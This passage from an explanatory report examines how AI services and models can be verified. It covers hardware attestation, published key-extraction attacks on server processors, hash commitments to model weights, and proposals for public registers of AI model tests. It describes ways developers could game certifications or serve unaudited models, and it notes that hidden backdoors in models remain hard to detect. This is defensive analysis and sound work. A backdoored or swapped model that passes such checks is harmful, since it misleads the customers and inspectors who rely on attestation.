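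Google had NCC Group examine its system, including the log, between April and September 2025. NCC Group (2025) noted that its coverage of several parts was limited, including the log and the attestation between some of the servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NCC found three problems in the attestation system and a timing weakness in the relay that could sometimes reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the timing weakness a low risk because so many people use the relay at once that an attacker would struggle to match a request to a person.

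Google describes the audit as a first step and promises ways for outsiders to verify more of the system later. Until then, users depend heavily on one company's 2025 findings. Google also still controls the infrastructure, according to eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI*.

These services are also beginning to keep more information. In September 2026 Google planned to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users from one device to another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). Apple's updated guide lists an agent that keeps limited information between requests. Stored information makes an assistant more useful, but researchers then have to check who can read it and when the service deletes it, as well as what happens during a single request.

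### When someone steals the hardware's key

Attestation works only while the signing key stays inside the chip. In 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected memory of server processors. All three require physical access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the type in the newest Intel and AMD servers.

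In TEE.fail, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement that a server is running approved software. The theft also undermines Nvidia's protection for GPUs, which relies on the processor beside the GPU. TEE.fail showed that an attacker could run AI models without any protection and still pass the attestation check.

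Intel and AMD both published advisories, but neither planned a fix, according to SC Media. They do not design these protections to withstand someone who can physically tamper with the server. This limit is defensible for a chip maker, since a customer can also choose a data centre with good physical security. But companies often sell confidential computing as protection from the data centre's owner, who has physical access to the servers.

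Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for 2026 list flaws in Intel's and AMD's firmware, the built-in software of their chips. One AMD flaw could have let malicious software on the host machine break into a customer's protected machine. Google had already put a defence in place before it published that bulletin. Firmware flaws like this are easier to deal with than TEE.fail, because the operator can install a fix.

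The physical attacks affect the three services differently. The researchers attacked Intel and AMD processors, so their results do not show that anyone can extract keys from Apple's own servers. Apple's hardware record and its second vendor's signature are sensible defences for the servers in Google's data centres, since a key stolen from one Intel chip should not be enough. WhatsApp's original design was more exposed. Trail of Bits found that the attestation did not have to come from one of Meta's machines, so a key from any AMD server might have worked. An attacker could have bought a server and extracted the key at home, without having to get past Meta's physical security.

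Another possible remedy is for an outside company to vouch for the machines. In June 2026 DigiCert announced that it would independently attest computers in Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). DigiCert calls itself neutral, but its certificate business depends on Google keeping it in Chrome's root store. Its signature could help expose a cloud company that misdescribes its machines, but would help less against a stolen chip key if DigiCert relied on the same chip for its information.

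Customers who suspect their provider of swapping models face the most difficult case. Cai and colleagues considered attestation the most robust defence against this, and found that it reduced the output of a server handling 64 requests at once by less than 3 per cent. But they published months before TEE.fail, and the suspected cheat is the provider, which may own the servers and be able to open them at any time. Attestation is much better evidence that the model hasn't been swapped by an intruder on the network or an employee without physical access to the machines.

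The provider would also have to include the model's weights in the measurements and publish their hash. With an open-weight model, the customer could compare that hash with the developer's signed release, but with a closed model, the customer could only compare it with an earlier hash to see whether the provider had changed the weights.

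## Proposals for a public register of AI releases and tests

When a developer announces that an outside laboratory has tested its new model, customers usually can't check that the model they use is the one the laboratory tested. A published hash of the weights could link the tested model to the one they use. Some proposals would log a model's whole history, from its training data and training run to its tests, release approval and any later withdrawal. So far, these proposals consist of a general standard, many drafts and a few research prototypes.

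### Logging a model that stays secret

The developer of a closed model won't publish the weights, but it can publish a commitment to them. It chooses a long random number, called a salt, puts it in front of the weights and publishes the hash of the whole:

```
c = SHA-256(salt ‖ weights)
```

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that nobody can find different weights that also fit c. If an inspector later asks which model c stands for, the developer hands over the salt and the weights, and the inspector recomputes the hash. The developer can't substitute a safer model, because its hash would not match c.

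The salt prevents people from guessing the hashed content, which matters most when the content is short. If a developer published an unsalted hash of a test result that could only be "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. Nobody can guess the weights of a large model, but an unsalted hash would let anyone check whether a model that a company claimed as its own was an unchanged copy of a free one. Some customers might therefore prefer the developer to leave out the salt.

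Any change to the weights, including quantization, requires a new commitment. The commitment doesn't cover the system prompt or any filters around the model, so the developer would have to hash those separately.

### Three entries for one model

Suppose Northlake, the invented developer from the section on open-weight models, now has a closed model. An equally invented evaluator, the Calder Institute, tests it. The log receives three signed statements:

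```
1   2 March    Northlake   We commit to model c.
2   20 April   Calder      We tested model c. The hash of our report is r.
3   4 May      Northlake   Our public service runs model c.
```

| Entry | What any reader can check | What needs an inspector with access | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northlake signed it, and it was in the log by 2 March | Whether c is the salted hash of a working model | Northlake committed to a model it never meant to release |
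| 2 | Calder signed it, c matches entry 1, and the published report matches r | Whether Calder tested weights that give c | Northlake let Calder test a different model |
| 3 | Northlake signed it, and it entered the log after Calder's statement | Whether the servers run weights that give c | Northlake serves a cheaper model, or changes the model later and logs nothing |

If Calder tested the model through an API, it had no access to the weights, so it could not have calculated the hash c and must have copied it from Northlake. Calder's entry would then be weaker evidence than it appears, because Calder could sign it in good faith and still be wrong. A useful register would therefore require evaluators to state whether they computed the hash themselves.

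All three entries can also be true but misleading. Luck and colleagues consider a developer who knows the test questions in advance and builds training data to suit them. In one of their experiments, a model scored over 99 per cent on the test set and under 30 per cent on new examples of the same kind. The developer used the same model throughout, so its hash would have matched at every stage. They examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable.

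Their remedy is to test with data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The log can help because entry 1 shows that Northlake had finalized its model by 2 March. If Calder draws new questions after that date, Northlake can't have trained this model to answer them. Calder can't safely reuse the questions once a developer has seen them, which makes honest testing more expensive.

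Northlake could also commission six tests and log only the best one. Schrock (2026), in an Internet-Draft on qualifying AI agents, proposes that the final approval include a hash covering every result in the test campaign, so leaving out a failure would invalidate the approval. This works only for tests that somebody recorded as part of the campaign. Another project, PRML, has evaluators commit to their pass mark before the test so they can't lower it afterwards. PRML can prove when the criteria existed but can't yet connect them to evidence from the test run, according to its funding request on Manifund.

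### Testing inside protected hardware

Calder and Northlake could let a computer's hardware calculate the hash, using the remote attestation described in the previous section. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's servers. The developer sends encrypted weights to a protected area of the machine, and the evaluator sends encrypted questions. The machine hashes both, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. That statement goes into a public log. Neither side sees the other's data, and Northlake can't give Calder a false hash.

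Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard tests, with 500 prompts each, on a quantized model with 8 billion weights. The protected test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. At these prices, the protected test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, which is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

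The design also lets a developer have a quantized copy of a model tested and then deploy the original, with a signed record that the copy was made from the original. The record doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantized model answered 51.4 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly and the full-precision model 58.9 per cent, although other settings also differed.

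Entry 3 is harder to verify, because Northlake could behave well only while an inspector was watching. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary customer. The provider has already committed to its model, and with each answer it must return a commitment to the numbers the model calculated along the way. The auditor reveals who it is only after receiving the answers, and then demands proof that they came from the committed model. By then the provider can't change its calculations. It has to keep about one kilobyte of data per token for a while so that it can provide this proof.

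Every answer could in principle come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Schnabl and colleagues consider that approach orders of magnitude slower than protected hardware.

### SCITT: a log for any signed statement

The IETF, which published the Certificate Transparency specifications, also has a general design for logs that could hold all of Northlake's and Calder's entries. It published this design, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026).

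In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about an artifact and sends it to the operator of a log. The operator checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, which it must also publish in the log. It must add the statement to the log before it returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof. A certificate log's SCT, by contrast, may be only a promise to add the certificate later. If the content is too sensitive to share, the issuer can sign a hash of it instead. To withdraw a model, Northlake would register a new statement about it, and the old one would remain visible.

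The operator doesn't have to judge whether a statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues say that registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. Issuers can also withhold statements from the log, so readers are supposed to reject any that lack a receipt from a log they trust. This works for a favorable test report, because a customer can refuse to rely on it if it isn't logged. It doesn't help if Calder finds a serious fault and never logs it, because customers then have no statement to reject.

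Withdrawals raise a similar problem. An inclusion proof shows that Northlake's deployment statement is in the log, but not whether a withdrawal followed. SCITT also allows many independent logs, so somebody has to search all the relevant ones, as certificate monitors do.

A register needs developers and evaluators to use the same format, but the IETF has not agreed on a SCITT format for AI models. In late November 2026, the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, included the June standard, a description of the programming interface awaiting publication, and two receipt formats at earlier stages. It also included 39 related documents, which are evidence of interest, but nearly all were drafts by individuals that the group had not adopted. About half name AI or software agents in their titles. In *draft-ietf-scitt-architecture-20 telechat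 Iotdir review*, Jason Livingood thought the architecture well worth pursuing but said that only later drafts would show whether it was practical.

### Whose word for the training?

Northlake's first entry identifies the exact finished model but does not record how Northlake trained it. Three designs are meant to supply that information. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, relies on the developer's signature. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), a prototype from Ghent University, relies on the platform that runs the training. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel Labs, relies on the processor.

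| | SCITT | Lifecycle draft | AIBoMGen | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Any statement about an artifact | Training data, weights, quantization, deployment, each answer | Data, settings, software and results of a training job | Inputs, outputs and operations of each step |
| Who signs | The issuer, and the log operator for receipts | The developer | The training platform | A key made in protected hardware |
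| What cryptography or hardware enforces | Signatures and an append-only log | Signatures and links between records | Signatures and hashes | The same, plus isolation of the running program |
| What readers take on trust | The content of statements | That the developer used the listed data and model | The platform's honesty and security | The hardware, the log's operator and the verifiers |
| What the source reports building | No implementation | No implementation | A prototype | A prototype |
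| Measured overhead | None reported | None reported | About 0.4 seconds per job | Under 8 per cent of training time |

Sharif's chain starts with a Merkle tree of all the training documents. Each later record, such as those for the weights and the deployment, contains the hash of the record before it, and the chain ends with a signature on each answer. A customer could trace an answer back to the list of training documents. The developer could also use an inclusion proof to show a court that a particular document was on the list without revealing the others.

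But the developer signs every link. The sample training record has fields for whether all the data was licensed and how many poisoned documents were found, and the developer fills in "true" and "0". If Northlake trained on a million pirated books and left them off the list, every signature would still be valid. It could also secretly switch to a cheaper model and keep signing answers with the old model's hash, unless separate hardware controlled the signing key. The draft doesn't require a public log either, so Northlake could show different chains to different customers. The draft's stated expiry date was 2 October 2026.

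A hash is a poor tool for finding particular material in a training set. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that small changes to a text change its hash even when the meaning stays the same. A novelist who searched the list for her book's hash would miss a copy with one extra space. The paper calls for research into a stronger method, in which the developer commits to its data before training and then proves that every training step used only that data.

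AIBoMGen is a platform that records a model's training itself instead of relying on the developer to do so. The developer uploads data, a starting model and settings, and the platform runs the training, hashes everything and signs the record with its own key. To prevent tampering, the platform doesn't let developers run their own code, which limits it to certain kinds of classification and regression in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. Each record took 0.4 seconds to produce, which was at most about 3 per cent of the running time of the test jobs, which lasted between 13 seconds and 4 minutes.

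Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. That might suit a hospital that trains small models, but a leading AI developer is unlikely to hand over its data and give up its own training code. The platform would also sign a record for poisoned data if the data was in the right format. The researchers leave publication in a log for later work.

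Atlas gives developers more freedom by running each step in protected hardware. The hardware signs hashes of the step's inputs and outputs, and each record includes the hashes of the records for those inputs. The prototype stores these records in an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's log. Before a later step uses a file, the software checks the file's history and can reject the file if it doesn't match.

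Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two fairly small language models, and they call their performance figures preliminary. They name GPU attestation as a gap, which matters because developers train large models on GPUs. They leave training across many machines to future work. They also exclude physical attacks, although researchers have since extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. The 8 per cent figure is encouraging for small jobs, but it is weak evidence about a training run on thousands of GPUs.

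Developers that don't need to keep anything secret can offer better evidence than any of these records. *OPEN-1B* (2026) aims to release a model's weights, training data, recipe, evaluations and the full graph of its training computations in a verifiable form. Outsiders can then examine the data instead of relying on a field marked "true".

### What the law requires

Several laws already make developers publish documents or report accidents. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE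 Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

None of these three laws requires a developer to publish a hash of its model or to put its reports in an append-only log. The EU comes closest to a register. Providers of most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to enter them in an EU database and record any withdrawal or recall there. They must also sign, by hand or electronically, a declaration that the system complies, and the system must automatically log its operation. But the signature doesn't cover the model's files, and the Act doesn't require the database to give outsiders proof that nobody has altered an old entry. After a delay agreed in 2026, these duties begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

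Some of the technical proposals claim to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Sharif matches his records to four of its articles. *A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts* (Dawkins, 2026) proposes logging evidence that companies have told people when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. Companies might use these methods to show that they comply, but the Act doesn't require them to.

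California's AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315 also address audits. An audit report would be more useful if it included the hash of the model the auditor examined, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but requires them to keep the full text for five years. If developers published a salted hash of the full text on the same day as the redacted version, the state could later confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

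### Who could refuse an unlogged model?

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. AI models have no equivalent of the browser, since people reach them through thousands of programs, most of which don't check which model is running.

Hubs such as Hugging Face could require a log entry with each upload. They have the files, so they could verify the hash themselves. But a developer who objected could publish the weights elsewhere, and a hub that turned away hobbyists would lose many of its uploads. A hub could start with the largest or most popular models.

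Cloud companies could refuse to run unlogged models on the machines they rent out. This would cover many closed models too, but some of the largest cloud companies also develop models, so they would be enforcing the rule against their competitors. Developers with their own data centres would avoid the check.

App stores can inspect an app but not the model it uses on a remote server. Apple or Google could require apps to check a server's attestation against a log before sending a request, as iPhones do with Private Cloud Compute. This would be the closest match to the browser's check, but almost every AI provider would have to rebuild its service first.

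Large buyers are a more realistic starting point because they can require logging and inspection in their contracts. For example, a public agency that uses AI to judge grant applications could follow the design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A rejected applicant with the signed record could then check that the agency had used the approved model, instructions and scoring rules on the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody had edited the result. If a developer logs its model publicly to win one such contract, all its other customers can use the log too.

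Unlike app stores, regulators can order inspections and fine a developer for a false entry, but they usually act after the event and only within their own territory. Removing a major model would also be harder than removing Symantec. A website can replace its certificate with an equivalent one from another CA, but a company that has built its products around one model may find that another behaves differently.

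### Secrets, costs and paperwork

Salted hashes reveal nothing about a model's weights, so using them in a register would address most of the concern developers may have about exposing trade secrets. Competitors could still learn from the timing of entries how often a developer finishes a model and how long testing takes. Birkholz and colleagues warn that such patterns can reveal the order in which a company built and signed its products. A developer could hide some of this by logging entries in batches, but the register would then provide weaker evidence of when each logged item existed.

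The cost to small developers depends on what the register requires. Hashing and signing takes minutes at most for all but the largest models, and the software is free. Independent tests with fresh questions, or tests in protected hardware, could cost more than a small company earns from its model. SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A register could do the same and require only a hash and signature from everyone else.

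The most serious objection is that a register could reassure people without informing them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the belief that transparent AI is trustworthy as a common misconception, partly because nobody has a generally effective way to detect a hidden backdoor, even with access to the weights. A log full of valid signatures could give customers the same false confidence that Symantec got from its partners' incomplete audits.

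Supporters can reply that a signed entry makes a false statement riskier for the developer. Without a register, a developer accused of serving an untested model can claim that the report referred to another version. A register would let an inspector who finds different weights on the servers use the developer's signature to prove that entry 3 was false.

That threat depends on how often inspectors check entries. If they checked a random 5 per cent of all entries, a developer with 20 false ones would have about a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. A developer with a single false entry would have only a 5 per cent chance, so inspectors should concentrate on the most widely used models rather than choose entirely at random.
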